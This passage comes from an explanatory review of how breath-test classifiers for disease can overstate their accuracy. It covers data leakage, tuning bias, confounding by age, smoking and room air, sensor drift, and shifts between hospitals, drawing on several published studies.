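5. Do the same for each of the other groups, starting afresh every time, and average the errors.
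6. Repeat step 3 on everyone to produce the final model, then test that model on new people.

### Scaling and correcting on all the data

Sensors differ in their range, so researchers usually rescale the readings before fitting a classifier. In *Diagnosis of ventilator-associated pneumonia using electronic nose sensor array signals*, Chen, Lin and Yang (2020) tested the breath of 59 ventilated patients in Taiwan, 33 of whom had pneumonia. They subtracted each sensor's mean across the whole data set from its readings and divided the result by the sensor's standard deviation. They then randomly assigned 80% of the patients to training and 20% to testing, so the test patients had already contributed to the means and standard deviations.

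In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) count any processing of training and test data together as leakage. Many statisticians are more lenient about steps that ignore the diagnoses, such as keeping the 1,000 features that vary most, because these steps give no feature an unfair advantage. The scaling in Chen's study probably did little harm, because it ignored who had pneumonia and one patient in 59 barely changes a mean. But a clinic has to scale each new patient's readings with constants fixed in advance, so a study that does the same is a better guide to how the test will perform there.

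Batch correction carries more risk. It removes differences between days or devices by shifting each batch of readings towards a common average. Some methods use the diagnoses to preserve the difference between ill and well people. If researchers apply such a method before splitting the data into training and test sets, it can pull each test patient's readings towards those of other people with the same diagnosis. The classifier then detects diagnostic information that the correction added to the readings. A correction that doesn't use the diagnoses avoids this problem, but it may still need a whole batch of test patients at once, and a clinic often has only one patient to test.

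Chen and colleagues also copied observations from the smaller group to balance the numbers of ill and well patients. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that copying observations before splitting the data can put the same patient in both the training and the test sets. Chen and colleagues do not state whether they copied observations before or after the split.

### Repeat samples from one person

Repeated breaths from the same person can leak between training and test data in the same way as copies. Marco explains the problem with a nearest-neighbour classifier and leave-one-out cross-validation. Suppose a study collects four breaths from each of 50 people, and each person's breath is distinctive because of diet, medicines or smoking. When the researchers leave out one breath, the most similar breath in the training data is usually another from the same person, with the same diagnosis. The accuracy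 can therefore approach 100% even if the disease has no effect on breath.

Splitting a patient's repeat breaths between training and test data inflates the accuracy more when the repeats are more alike. In the asthma study by Sas and colleagues, breaths taken five minutes apart agreed closely in most children, so splitting them would have leaked a lot of information. Splitting would have leaked less in van Riswijk's bowel cancer study, because the two breaths from each patient agreed poorly.

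Kapoor and Narayanan describe a case from the study of tissue under the microscope. Researchers wanted to predict gene mutations in new patients but had put observations of the same patients in both the training and test sets. The simplest remedy is to use one set of readings per person. Chen and colleagues, for example, measured each breath ten times, discarded the first measurement and averaged the rest. Researchers who want to keep repeated samples can put all of a person's samples in either the training set or the test set.

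Marco recommends going further and leaving out one block at a time. A block is a set of samples that share a condition, such as the day of measurement or the humidity. A random split puts breaths from the same day in both the training and test sets, and Marco argues that a sensor then needs only minimal repeatability to do well. Leaving out a whole day makes the model classify breaths from a day that was not in its training data, as it will have to in practice.

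Blocking works only for variation that the study contains and the researchers know about. A study at one hospital can hold out the samples from one day or one operator for testing, but it has no samples from a second hospital to test on. Kapoor and Narayanan add that researchers often don't know all the ways their samples are related.

### Tuning a model and choosing the best result

Most classifiers have settings that the researcher must choose, such as the number of trees in a random forest. Researchers usually try many combinations and keep the one with the lowest cross-validated error. That figure underestimates the error on new patients, because it is the lowest of many imprecise estimates.

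Suppose researchers test 20 useless classifiers on 30 people, half of them ill. Each classifier is right half the time on average, but if their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will be right about 67% of the time. Choosing settings, sensors or thresholds by their results on the test data inflates accuracy in the same way. Real classifiers fitted to the same data tend to make similar mistakes, which reduces the inflation.

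Chen and colleagues tried eight classifiers on 13 test patients, seven with pneumonia and six without. Four classifiers diagnosed ten patients correctly and the other four diagnosed eleven, so the best accuracy (85%) and the worst (77%) differed by one patient. The confidence interval for the best ran from 55% to 98%. The team reported all eight results and their mean, 81%. They write that most electronic-nose studies try many methods and report only the most accurate, and they ask other researchers to stop doing so. Reviews such as Yang and colleagues' then pool those best results.

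Nested cross-validation removes this bias by keeping the test group out of the choice of features and settings. In an outer loop, researchers hold back one group of people. In an inner loop, they run a complete cross-validation on everyone else to choose the features and settings. They then fit the best combination to those same people and test it on the group held back, repeating the process for each outer group. Each round produces a slightly different model, and Marco suggests comparing them, because large differences mean that the final model depends heavily on who took part.

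A study from Munich lets readers compare a nested estimate with less strict ones on the same breath samples. For *Point‐of‐care breath sample analysis by semiconductor‐based E‐Nose technology*, Woehrle, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2024) collected breath from 63 hospital patients with COVID-19 pneumonia and 63 uninfected people, and measured it with ten metal-oxide sensors. They gave the data to three teams that worked independently: medical statisticians at the university (team A), an AI company (team B) and space physicists at Airbus (team C).

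| Team | Analysis | Error rate | Roughly how many wrong out of 126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Random forest and penalised regression, nested cross-validation | 0.13–0.19 | 16–24 |
| B | Boosted decision trees, all sensors, default settings | 0.143 | 18 |
| B | The same, with tuned settings | 0.079 | 10 |
| B | Sensor 9 only, default settings | 0.104 | 13 |
| B | Sensor 9 only, first ten seconds, tuned settings | 0.065 | 8 |
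| C | Random forest, sensor 9 only, tuned settings | 0.062 | 8 |

Team B chose sensor 9 because it mattered most in their analysis of all ten sensors, then chose the first ten seconds because those mattered most in their analysis of sensor 9. Team C chose the same sensor after preliminary tests, and their error figure comes from the best combination of settings they found. Both teams made these choices using the same 126 people on whom they measured the error, so their lowest error figures are probably too low.

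The size of the bias is uncertain because tuning can genuinely improve a model, and the teams differed in their classifiers and in how they divided the data. Only tests on new patients could show how much of the gap between 6% and 19% was real, and the study did not include any. Until then, team A's range is safer to plan with. Woehrle and colleagues write that nested cross-validation gave an unbiased estimate but "less impressive" results.

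The choice of figure affects the study's main claim, that the breath test performs about as well as PCR, the standard laboratory test for the virus. The paper quotes a sensitivity of up to 92.8% and a specificity of up to 97.6% for PCR, which would mean an error rate of about 5% in equal numbers of infected and uninfected people. Teams B and C come close to that error rate, but team A's is around three times as high.

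All three teams found sensor 9 the most informative, and Woehrle and colleagues consider this finding robust. It did not depend on which team did the analysis. But the teams all analysed the same set of breaths, so if something other than the infection had affected sensor 9 during collection, all three would probably still have picked out that sensor.

### How common leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, looked for papers in which researchers reported errors in their own field's machine-learning studies. They found 22 such papers, from 17 fields. All 22 reported leakage, in a total of 294 studies. The true number is probably higher, because most of the researchers checked only the text of the studies, not their code.

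They sort leakage into eight types. Four come from failing to separate training and test data properly: having no test set, preprocessing both sets together, using both to select features, and having duplicates across them. A fifth comes from giving the model information it should not have, as in a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether people took drugs for it. The other three involve test data that don't match the claim, because they come from an earlier time than the training data, from samples related to the training data, or from an unrepresentative group. Many researchers would call the last of these sampling bias, so the total of 294 covers more than leakage in the narrow sense.

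Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined research on predicting civil wars. Several papers had reported that complex machine-learning models greatly outperformed logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Four papers compared the two, and all four had leakage. One team had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, two had wrongly reused a data set with filled-in values, and the fourth had used stand-ins for the outcome as inputs. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected these errors, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better than logistic regression.

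Readers could not have found any of the four errors from the papers alone. A doctor who has only the published article on a breath test often can't detect such errors either, as the uncertainty over copied patients in Chen's study shows. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore propose that researchers complete a "model info sheet", with 21 questions that require them to argue that each type of leakage is absent. Researchers can still give wrong answers, and outsiders can verify the answers only if they can rerun the analysis.

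Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list that the two researchers maintain, had grown to 41 papers, 30 fields and 648 affected studies by May 2024. Where the list gives the number of studies examined, the share with errors ranges from 15% in one review of brain imaging to all 17 studies in a review of satellite imaging. Genomics may be the closest comparison for breath research, because both take many measurements from few people. In one genomics review, 23 of 41 studies had selected features using the training and test data together.

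These shares do not show how common leakage is in science as a whole, since the list includes only reviews that found errors. Breath analysis is not among the fields listed. Most are medical, which a follow-up post, *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, attributes to closer checking in medicine, where errors can do more harm. The post also calls the total of about 650 a vast underestimate. An affected study's evidence is weaker than it appeared, but its finding may still hold when tested properly. Narayanan reports having made such errors several times himself.

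### What nested cross-validation and permutation tests can detect

Researchers can use a permutation test to check whether their result could be due to chance. They shuffle the diagnoses among the participants, repeat the analysis and record the accuracy, many times over. Shuffling removes any real link between breath and disease, so the recorded accuracies show how well the method does by chance. If 10 of 1,000 shuffled runs are at least as accurate as the real one, the p-value is about 0.01.

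The test can expose leakage only if the researchers repeat every step of the analysis after each shuffle. In the simulation with 5,000 random features, an analyst who chooses the features again after each shuffle of the classes will get an error near 3% every time. The original 3% is then no better than the shuffled results, which reveals the leakage. If the analyst instead keeps the 100 features chosen with the original classes, the error in the shuffled runs will be about 50%, and the original 3% will look like overwhelming evidence of a real effect.

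When people give more than one breath sample, researchers running a permutation test have to shuffle the diagnoses between people, so that all the breaths from one person share one label. The shuffled runs then benefit from the repeat samples as much as the real run does. If the researchers shuffle between breaths instead, one person's breaths end up with different diagnoses, the shuffled runs do badly, and the leaking model's result looks significant.

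A small p-value also doesn't mean a test is accurate enough to use. Marco describes a measurement that differed between two groups with a p-value of around 0.0001 but had an AUC of only 0.68. With enough participants, even a very weak signal will pass a permutation test.

Nested cross-validation estimates a model's accuracy without the bias from selection and tuning. The difference between this estimate and an ordinary cross-validated one, for the same method and data, roughly shows how much of the apparent accuracy came from the researchers' choices. Nested cross-validation corrects for repeat samples only if the researchers keep each person's samples together in both loops.

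Neither nested cross-validation nor a permutation test can detect confounding, where patients and controls differ in something besides the disease that the model can use to tell them apart. For example, nurses might collect every patient's breath on a ward and every control's breath in an office, where the air is different. Every group that nested cross-validation holds back contains this difference, so a model that recognises ward air scores well in all of them. The permutation test shuffles the diagnoses, which breaks their link with the air as well as with the disease. The real result therefore beats the shuffled ones, and the test gives a small p-value even though the model is recognising ward air, not the disease.

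Neither method can detect site shift, because both rearrange data that the researchers already have. Data from one hospital contain no information about how the sensors will respond to the air, patients and procedures of another.

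## Confounding and patient selection: when the model detects something other than the disease

Any difference between patients and controls that affects their breath samples, such as age, medicines or the month of collection, can raise a model's reported accuracy. Models that analyse chest X-rays or coughs have the same weakness.

An age difference between patients and healthy people can predict who is ill about as accurately as a breath test. *Expiratory flow rate, breath hold and anatomic dead space influence electronic nose* (Bikov, Hernadi and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 patients with lung cancer, average age 60, with 37 healthy people, average age 44. If the ages in each group follow a bell curve with the reported spread, calling everyone over 52 ill would be right about 75% of the time. The electronic nose, a Cyranose 320, was right 69% to 78% of the time, depending on how people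 breathed out. This accuracy alone can't show whether the device was detecting cancer or age.

The patients and controls differed in smoking history and health as well as age. All the patients had smoked, whereas 27 of the 37 controls never had. Twelve patients had COPD, four had diabetes and 13 were having chemotherapy, while none of the controls had any chronic illness.

### How other differences reach the breath

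In *The Role of Electronic Noses in Phenotyping Patients*, Scarlata, Finamore and colleagues (2020) report that metabolism changes with age, which can alter common breath compounds such as isoprene and acetone. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Exhaled Breath Analysis for Diabetes Diagnosis and Monitoring* cites a study of 1,417 adults in which age, sex, weight and smoking each had a significant effect on breath. Bikov's team found that one component of the breathprint rose with age among the cancer patients (a correlation of 0.56) but found no such link in the healthy group. *The Use of Breath Analysis in the Management of Lung Cancer* lists several studies that found no effect of age, one of them with only 20 people. In *Detection of lung, breast, colorectal, and prostate cancers from exhaled breath*, age, sex, smoking and medicines had no effect on the output of an array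 of nanoparticle sensors in 59 healthy volunteers, although GC-MS did find compounds linked to such factors in their breath.

The small studies that found no effect are weaker evidence than the large one that did. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to count as significant, and with 59 people about 0.26. A classifier can combine several effects that are each too weak for studies this small to detect.

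Cigarette smoke adds compounds to the breath. Koureas, Kirgou and colleagues (2020), in *Target Analysis of Volatile Organic Compounds in Exhaled Breath for Lung Cancer*, found about six times as much benzene in smokers' breath as in other people's. *Common Strategies and Factors Affecting Off-Line Breath Sampling* also attributes acetonitrile, toluene and styrene to smoking, which it calls the most important factor to control. Thavasi and colleagues explain that years of smoking also inflame and reshape the airways, which alters the breath even when a person has not smoked that day, so asking people not to smoke before the test does not remove this effect. Bikov's team asked smokers to abstain for six hours, and the breathprints of healthy smokers still differed from those of people who had never smoked. When the team compared the cancer patients with only the ten healthy smokers, the device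 detected 26 of the 27 cancers but correctly cleared only four of the ten smokers.

Thavasi and colleagues report that food can add dozens of reproducible features to a breath profile within minutes. A ketogenic diet, which is very low in carbohydrate, can raise the acetone in a healthy person's breath fivefold. Breath also varies from day to day in the same person. *Effects of dietary nutrients on volatile breath metabolites* reports a standard deviation of roughly 30% of the average for ammonia, acetone and isoprene over about a month. Such variation makes a test less accurate even when it affects patients and controls alike, and it becomes confounding when it differs between the groups, as fasting did in the Tianjin lung cancer study.

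Medicines can reach the breath even if they hardly evaporate. Thavasi and colleagues describe an experiment in which mice given the antidepressant venlafaxine exhaled it on tiny droplets, at levels that followed those in their blood. If only diagnosed patients take a drug, a test could identify them perfectly in a study by detecting it, but the drug would be absent from the undiagnosed people the test is supposed to find. Bikov's team found no difference between patients who were having chemotherapy and those who were not, but with groups of 13 and 14 people, they could have missed a moderate difference.

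Other illnesses can be just as misleading. In Bikov's cancer patients, another component of the breathprint was correlated with lung function. When the team left out the patients with COPD, the device still separated the groups better than chance, but sensitivity fell from 63% to 60% and specificity from 78% to 63%. Some of the original signal may therefore have come from COPD. Scarlata and colleagues add that acid reflux, which is not a lung disease, can also change the breathprint of people with COPD.

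The air in the room matters as well. For most of the 19 compounds that Koureas's team measured, the amount in the breath correlated strongly with the amount in the room. Hewitt, Belluomo and colleagues (2022) reported a more reassuring result in *Variation of volatile organic compound levels within ambient room air*. On ten days, they sampled the air in five places at St Mary's Hospital in London, including an endoscopy unit, an operating theatre complex and a laboratory. The air differed between places and between morning and afternoon, probably in part because of cleaning products. However, breath samples from one investigator did not differ measurably between the five places.

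Both findings can be true. Hewitt's team compared whole profiles of 113 compounds from one person. Such a comparison might miss a change in a few compounds, but a classifier can rely on those few. The investigator also had to spend only ten minutes in each place before giving a sample, while patients may spend days on a ward. Hewitt and colleagues still recommend sampling the room air alongside the breath. They cite a study that found sevoflurane, an anaesthetic gas, in the breath of hospital workers but not of people who worked elsewhere.

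### How people breathe out

The way a person exhales changes the sample. A slower breath gives compounds more time to pass between the airway walls and the air. Holding the breath lets compounds from deep in the lungs build up. The first part of each breath comes from the upper airways, where little gas passes to or from the blood. Bikov's team asked all 64 people to breathe out in four ways.

| Way of breathing out | Cross-validated accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
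|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (50 ml per second), first 500 ml discarded | 70% | 63% | 78% |
| Faster (75 ml per second), first 500 ml discarded | 78% | 81% | 76% |
| Slowly, after holding the breath for ten seconds | 70% | 78% | 65% |
| Slowly, first 500 ml kept | 69% | 67% | 70% |

The breathprints of the two groups differed significantly in all four cases, so the device could tell the groups apart however people breathed out, but its accuracy varied with the way they did it. The best and worst accuracies differ by about six people, and chance could account for some of that. But exhaling faster or holding the breath significantly changed the breathprints of the healthy people. If breathless patients exhale more slowly than healthy controls and nobody regulates the flow, a classifier can separate the groups by exhalation speed alone.

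### When the order of measurement identifies the gas

Because sensors drift, their readings depend partly on when they were taken. A team that tests its patients in spring and its controls in autumn may be able to tell them apart by drift alone. The clearest demonstration used pure gases instead of breath. *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues, 2021) examines a public data set from 2013 that had become a standard test for gas-recognition software. It contains 18,000 recordings of ten gases, made with 72 metal-oxide sensors in a wind tunnel over 16 months. Each recording lasts 260 seconds, and the gas enters the tunnel only after the first 20.

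From the recording times in the data file names, Dennler's team worked out that the original researchers had measured the gases in batches, often weeks apart, and had never alternated gases from one recording to the next. The sensors' baseline, their reading before any gas arrives, had drifted over the same months, so it often differed from one gas to another.

Dennler's team then trained a simple classifier on a random 80% of the recordings from one group of sensors and tested it on the rest. They gave it only the first tenth of a second of each recording, recorded almost 20 seconds before any gas entered the tunnel. It identified the correct gas 94.3% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing.

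The usual correction is to subtract the baseline, so that every recording starts at zero. This necessarily reduced the accuracy in the first tenth of a second to chance. But five seconds into the recording, before any gas had reached the sensors, the accuracy was clearly above chance again, and by 35 seconds it was about 80%. Some gas may have reached the sensors by then, but it can't explain the result at five seconds. The sensors also drift within each recording, and this drift differed between batches.

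To find out how hard the task really was, the team picked three gases that the original researchers had measured close together in time. They left out the sensor that drifted most and used a group of sensors less affected by drift. With the baseline subtracted, accuracy stayed close to the 33% expected from guessing until the gas entered the tunnel, then rose to slightly above 60%. Accuracy on the full data set, with ten gases to choose from, had been nearly 100%. The sensors in the second analysis stood slightly to one side of the gas stream, which may explain part of the difference.

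At least 17 publications had used the data set to test gas classification. Three members of the team, Dennler, van Schaik and Schmuker, re-examined one of them in *Limitations in odour recognition and generalisation in a neuromorphic olfactory circuit* (2023). It was a 2020 study by Imam and Cleland of an algorithm based on the brain's smell circuits. Dennler and colleagues first reproduced the algorithm's recognition of toluene from readings taken 90 seconds into the recording, then got the same level of recognition from readings taken at 15 seconds, when the tunnel contained no toluene. The original study had mostly tested the algorithm on its own training recordings with 60% of the values replaced by noise. When Dennler and colleagues tested it on separate recordings of the same gases, it failed to recognise them. An eight-line program that looked up the most similar stored recording did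 at least as well on the original task.

The random split could not have exposed the drift problem, because recordings from each batch were in both the training and the test data. Holding out a whole batch, as Marco recommends, is a better check. But if a gas appears in only one batch, holding out that batch leaves no example of the gas to train on. Dennler's team therefore recommend measuring the gases in random order or, failing that, measuring each gas in several batches at different times. They also recommend measuring a reference gas at short intervals to track the drift. In a breath study, the equivalent of randomizing the gases is to test patients and controls in mixed order on the same days.

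Dennler and colleagues praise the data set's creators for publishing the raw readings and recording times, which made it possible to find the fault. One of those creators, Jordi Fonollosa, co-wrote the 2021 paper.

### Whether age explains the mesothelioma failure

The patients in the mesothelioma study were on average more than ten years older than the controls, at 66.4 versus 55.7 years in the original groups and 70.0 versus 55.7 in the new ones. Age is therefore an obvious possible explanation for the model's original accuracy of 87%.

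But a model that detected age would have continued to work. If the ages follow bell curves with the reported spread, age alone would have had an AUC (the chance that a random patient is older than a random control) of about 0.84 in the original groups and 0.89 in the new ones. A model based on age should therefore have done slightly better on the new people, but accuracy fell to 41%. Age can't explain that drop on its own, though it may have contributed to the original 87% if something else, such as the change of peak analyst, later disrupted the signal.

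Age raises a more serious doubt about the updated model. The model's AUC of 0.75 is lower than the 0.89 that age alone would give in the same 123 people, so nobody yet knows whether the model adds anything to knowing a person's age. The one peak that Janssens and colleagues found to be weakly related to age, P15, is not in the updated model, which counts against age as the source of the model's signal. However, they checked only among the patients, whose ages vary less than those of patients and controls together.

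### The very ill against the healthy

Many early studies of a test compare people who already have a diagnosis with healthy volunteers. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) explains that these patients tend to be the sickest and the volunteers the healthiest. This raises the test's sensitivity, because severe disease is easier to detect, and its specificity, because healthy people have few conditions that could cause a false alarm.

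Suppose a breath test detects 95% of advanced cancers but only 50% of early ones. Its sensitivity is 86% in a study where 80% of the cancers are advanced, but the same test has a sensitivity of 59% in a clinic where 80% are early. Suppose also that it correctly clears 95% of healthy people but only 60% of people with another lung disease. If seven in ten of the clinic's patients without cancer have such a disease, the test's specificity falls from 95% to about 70%.

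Koureas's study shows how the choice of controls affects results in real breath samples. In Larissa, Greece, the team recruited 51 patients with lung cancer, 38 patients who had abnormal scans but turned out not to have cancer, and 53 healthy people. Using the 19 VOCs, a random forest separated the cancer patients from the healthy people with 88.5% accuracy, and the patients without cancer from the healthy people with 82% accuracy. But neither the random forest nor the other two methods the team tried could adequately separate the two patient groups from each other.

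If the team had recruited only cancer patients and healthy people, they could have reported a lung cancer test that was 88.5% accurate. But the compounds seem to have indicated only that a person had some kind of lung disease, which the doctors already knew from the scans. A Taiwanese team found something similar. Their test was 100% accurate in healthy controls and 67% accurate in controls with other diseases.

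Koureas and colleagues suggest a biological reason. Several of the compounds that differed, such as toluene and styrene, are pollutants that the body probably doesn't make. Damaged lungs may take them up and clear them differently. The difference would then be a real effect of lung disease, but not specific to cancer.

Pavlou and colleagues cite a review by Lijmer and colleagues of 184 studies of other kinds of diagnostic test. In that review, studies that recruited patients and controls separately overestimated the diagnostic odds ratio threefold. This ratio is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a ratio of 81. A third of that is 27, which corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 84% each, so the average bias is smaller than "threefold" suggests. The bias can be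 much larger for a particular test, and Pavlou and colleagues give the example of MRI scans for ruptured breast implants, which performed 14 times better in studies of patients with symptoms than in studies of patients without them.

*A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* also found consistent evidence that recruiting patients and controls separately affects accuracy, as do disease severity and participants' characteristics. These effects were generally stronger for sensitivity than for specificity. But poor patient selection doesn't always inflate results. *Design-related bias in studies investigating diagnostic tests for venous thromboembolic diseases* analysed 308 studies of tests for blood clots, and the odds ratios were, if anything, lower in those with high or unclear risk of bias in patient selection, though the difference could easily be due to chance. This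 risk category also covers many faults besides the use of healthy controls, so the result doesn't make comparisons with healthy people, such as the one that gave 88.5%, any more reliable.

### The same test when the disease is rare

A team that recruits patients and controls separately also decides what share of the participants is ill, often around half. The positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, depends heavily on this choice. If p is the share of people who have the disease, then:

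Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The table applies this to 1,000 people and a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| Share of people with the disease | Correct positive results | False positive results | Share of positive results that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

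At 1% prevalence, about eleven in twelve people with a positive result are healthy. A negative result is right 99.9% of the time, but 99% of the people tested do not have the disease. The specificity would have to be about 99.1% for even half the positive results to be correct.

A test with these figures can still be useful, because a positive result raises a person's probability of disease from 1% to 8%, which may justify a scan if the scan is safe and cheap enough. But the 8% assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay at 90% outside the study. If they were 59% and 70%, as in the clinic example, only about 2% of positive results would be correct at a prevalence of 1%.

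### What the remedies leave uncorrected

Researchers can remove differences in age, sex and smoking by choosing controls who closely match the patients, but a rough match leaves some of the difference in place. Bikov's patients had smoked an average of 60 pack-years (one pack-year is 20 cigarettes a day for a year), compared with 31 for the healthy smokers, so even the comparison among smokers left a twofold difference in exposure. Researchers also can't match people on something they haven't recorded. In Koureas's study, the patients and controls were of similar age, but the model still detected lung disease in general instead of cancer.

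Many studies also tell participants not to eat, drink or smoke for two or three hours before the test. *Breathomics*, a review of breath tests for breast cancer, notes that the benefit of such rules has not yet been established. Excluding people with other illnesses makes the groups more alike, but it removes the people most likely to cause false alarms in practice.

Statistical adjustment has a similar purpose to matching. A researcher can put age into a regression model along with the breath score and check whether the score still predicts the disease. This works only if the ages of patients and controls overlap enough, and only for factors the team has measured well. Koureas's team adjusted for smoking in a simple way, by analysing active smokers and other participants separately. Most of the same compounds differed between patients and controls in both groups, so smoking probably doesn't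 explain their result. But this analysis didn't separate the effect of cancer from that of other lung diseases.

Subtracting the room air from a breath measurement may not remove the room's influence. Suppose the body absorbs 40% of a solvent that a person inhales. If the room contains a concentration R and the body adds an amount E, the breath contains 0.6R + E. Subtracting R leaves E − 0.4R, which still depends on the room but now falls as R rises. *Effects of a Volatile Organic Compound Filter on Breath Profiles* points out more generally that subtraction ignores gas exchange, the airways and how well the lungs are ventilated.

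Subtracting room air also misses earlier exposure. A hospital worker who has absorbed sevoflurane in an operating theatre and then gives a sample in a clean office will breathe out more of it than is in the office air, so after subtraction the gas will look like a product of the worker's own body. Subtraction made little difference to Koureas's results. The random forest separated patients without cancer from healthy people with 82% accuracy before subtraction and 80% after. Janssens and colleagues had also subtracted room air, and their model still failed on new people.

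People can instead breathe clean air before the test, but this also has problems. Hewitt and colleagues cite a study in which breathing synthetic air reduced the signal from 39 compounds but increased it from 29 others. *Breath Analysis for Lung Cancer Early Detection* adds that nobody yet knows how long the body needs to adjust to filtered air.

Researchers can also use room-air samples to check for confounding, by training the same type of classifier on the room air alone and labelling each sample with the diagnosis of the person who gave breath there. The air should contain almost no information about who is ill, so the AUC on held-back samples should be close to 0.5. If it is clearly higher, either the air or the state of the sensors differed between patients and controls, and the breath model may have used that difference.

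This is a negative control, a test on data in which the effect of interest should be absent. Dennler's test on the first tenth of a second of each recording was another. The room-air samples from the mesothelioma study would also allow such a test.

Passing the room-air test gives only limited reassurance. With 50 patients and 50 controls, a useless classifier can easily have an AUC anywhere between about 0.38 and 0.62, so a small study can miss a moderate difference in the air. Room air also contains almost no trace of a person's age, diet, medicines or other illnesses. Researchers can check for differences in these by trying to predict the diagnosis from questionnaire answers, and can do the same with the date and time of the breath test. A successful prediction shows a difference that the breath model could have used, but doesn't prove that it did.

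### The makers' reply

Breathomix, the company behind the SpiroNose, argues that a diagnostic test should not aim to exclude or control every confounder. Its *Confounding Factors in Breath Analysis* (2026) recommends collecting breath from a broad range of patients in ordinary clinics, with their usual meals, medicines and other illnesses. The company argues that a classifier can find the pattern of the disease despite this variation if the data set is large enough. Breathomix says it drops patterns that lose accuracy in particular subgroups, clinics or separate groups of patients.

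Ordinary patients vary a great deal. In *Exhaled breath analysis with the use of an electronic nose*, a trial in people with advanced melanoma, 55% of the 62 patients had eaten within three hours of the test. About a quarter had drunk alcohol in the previous day, and about half had other illnesses that could affect their breath. A test that worked only in people who had fasted and had no other illness would be of little use to patients like these.

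Varied data help when a confounder is about equally common in patients and controls, because using it then doesn't improve the classifier's accuracy. But if the confounder is associated with the disease, the classifier can still use it to guess the diagnosis, even in varied data. Suppose that 80% of the patients and 40% of the controls smoke. With equal numbers in each group, a classifier that guesses from smoking alone is right 70% of the time, whether the study has 100 people or 100,000. A larger study only lets the classifier estimate the effect of smoking on breath more precisely.

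Breathomix calls external validation across hospitals, populations and devices the decisive test. The SpiroNose model for lung cancer has passed part of that test, with an AUC of 0.92 in the new patients in Buma's study. All of those patients had COPD, so the model can't have distinguished those with lung cancer from those without it by detecting COPD.

But external validation exposes a confounder only if its link with the disease differs in the new group. If people with lung cancer are older and smoke more than other patients at every hospital, a model that detects age and smoking will do fairly well at all of them, while adding nothing to what doctors already know. A validation study should therefore test a model that uses only age, sex, smoking and known illnesses, and measure how much the breath score adds to it. It should also report accuracy among people who are alike in these respects,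 such as smokers of similar age with and without cancer. If the unchanged breath model can still distinguish people with cancer from similar people without it at hospitals that supplied none of its training data, that would be strong evidence for the makers' view.

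## Changes of hospital, device and time, and attempts to correct for them

A breath model free of leakage and confounding can still fail at another hospital, or at the same hospital a year later. The patients, the air, the sensors and even the disease can change, while the model still applies a rule fitted to the old data.

### Three kinds of shift

Let x be a breathprint, the set of features that the software takes from one breath, and let y be 1 if the person has the disease and 0 if not. A classifier in effect estimates P(y | x), the probability of disease given the breathprint. P(x) describes how common each breathprint is among the people tested, and P(y) is the share of them who are ill. P(x | y) describes how common each breathprint is among ill people and, separately, among well people.

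The distribution of inputs changes when P(x) differs in the new setting but P(y | x) stays the same. For example, a clinic might see more people with COPD than the hospital that built the model, while a patient with any given breathprint is equally likely to have cancer at either site. The model may still fail at the clinic if it learned the link between breathprint and cancer badly for breathprints that were rare in its training data.

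The disease rate changes when P(y) differs but P(x | y) stays the same, as when a hospital takes a test built on equal numbers of ill and well people and uses it for screening. Sensitivity and specificity don't change, but the probabilities that the model gives are wrong. Simple arithmetic corrects them:

New odds of disease = old odds × (odds of disease in the new setting / odds of disease in the training data)

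Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of ill and healthy people gives someone an 80% probability of disease, which is odds of 4 to 1. If 5% of the people at the new clinic are ill, the odds of disease there are 1 to 19. Multiplying the two gives the person corrected odds of 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%.

When P(x | y), the distribution of breathprints among people with a given diagnosis, changes, the same breathprint no longer means the same thing. A new variant of a virus can cause this change if infected people exhale different compounds. An ageing sensor can also cause it, because the classifier works from the sensor's readings, which can change even when the breath does not. Correcting for this usually requires new samples from people whose diagnosis is known.

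A move to another hospital can involve all three changes at once.

### Why the same breath gives different readings

As a simplification, suppose that a sensor's reading is r = a + s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + …, where a is the sensor's baseline in clean air, c₁ and c₂ are the concentrations of two compounds, and s₁ and s₂ are the sensor's sensitivities to them. The responses of real metal-oxide sensors don't simply add, but the formula shows where each physical cause acts.

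Humidity and temperature alter a sensor's baseline and sensitivities, which also differ slightly between new sensors of the same type. Background air adds its own compounds to the sample, and residue from one person's sample can linger in the tubing or on the sensor and add to the next person's reading. Ageing changes the baseline and sensitivities over months, and a high concentration of a gas can poison a sensor, as Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2021) explain in *TDACNN*, a paper on correcting drift.

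Manufacturers can limit some of these effects. In the package insert for its COVID-19 breath test, InspectIR (2022) restricts use to rooms between 20 and 30 °C with a relative humidity of 40% to 60%. One of the four sites in the company's main study was a drive-up tent in Florida, where such conditions are hard to guarantee, and the insert gives only a combined sensitivity for the four sites. The company also checked for residue by alternating weak samples with samples at 1,000 times the device's detection limit. In 20 runs, no strong sample affected the weak one after it.

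Calibration can correct some changes in a sensor. Measuring clean air gives the sensor's current baseline, and measuring a reference gas gives its current sensitivity to that gas. But its sensitivities to different compounds can change by different amounts. Because breath contains hundreds of compounds, a sensor that measures the reference gas correctly may still give a wrong reading for a patient's breath.

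### One lung cancer test at two hospitals

The clearest measurement of site shift in breath testing comes from Taiwan. In *Cross-site validation of lung cancer diagnosis by electronic nose with deep learning*, Lee, Kao and colleagues (2024) recruited 168 people at the Hsin-Chu branch of National Taiwan University Hospital and 63 at the main hospital in Taipei, 60 km away. The Hsin-Chu group had 90 people with lung cancer, 62 with other lung diseases and 16 healthy people, and the Taipei group had 28, 25 and 10 respectively.

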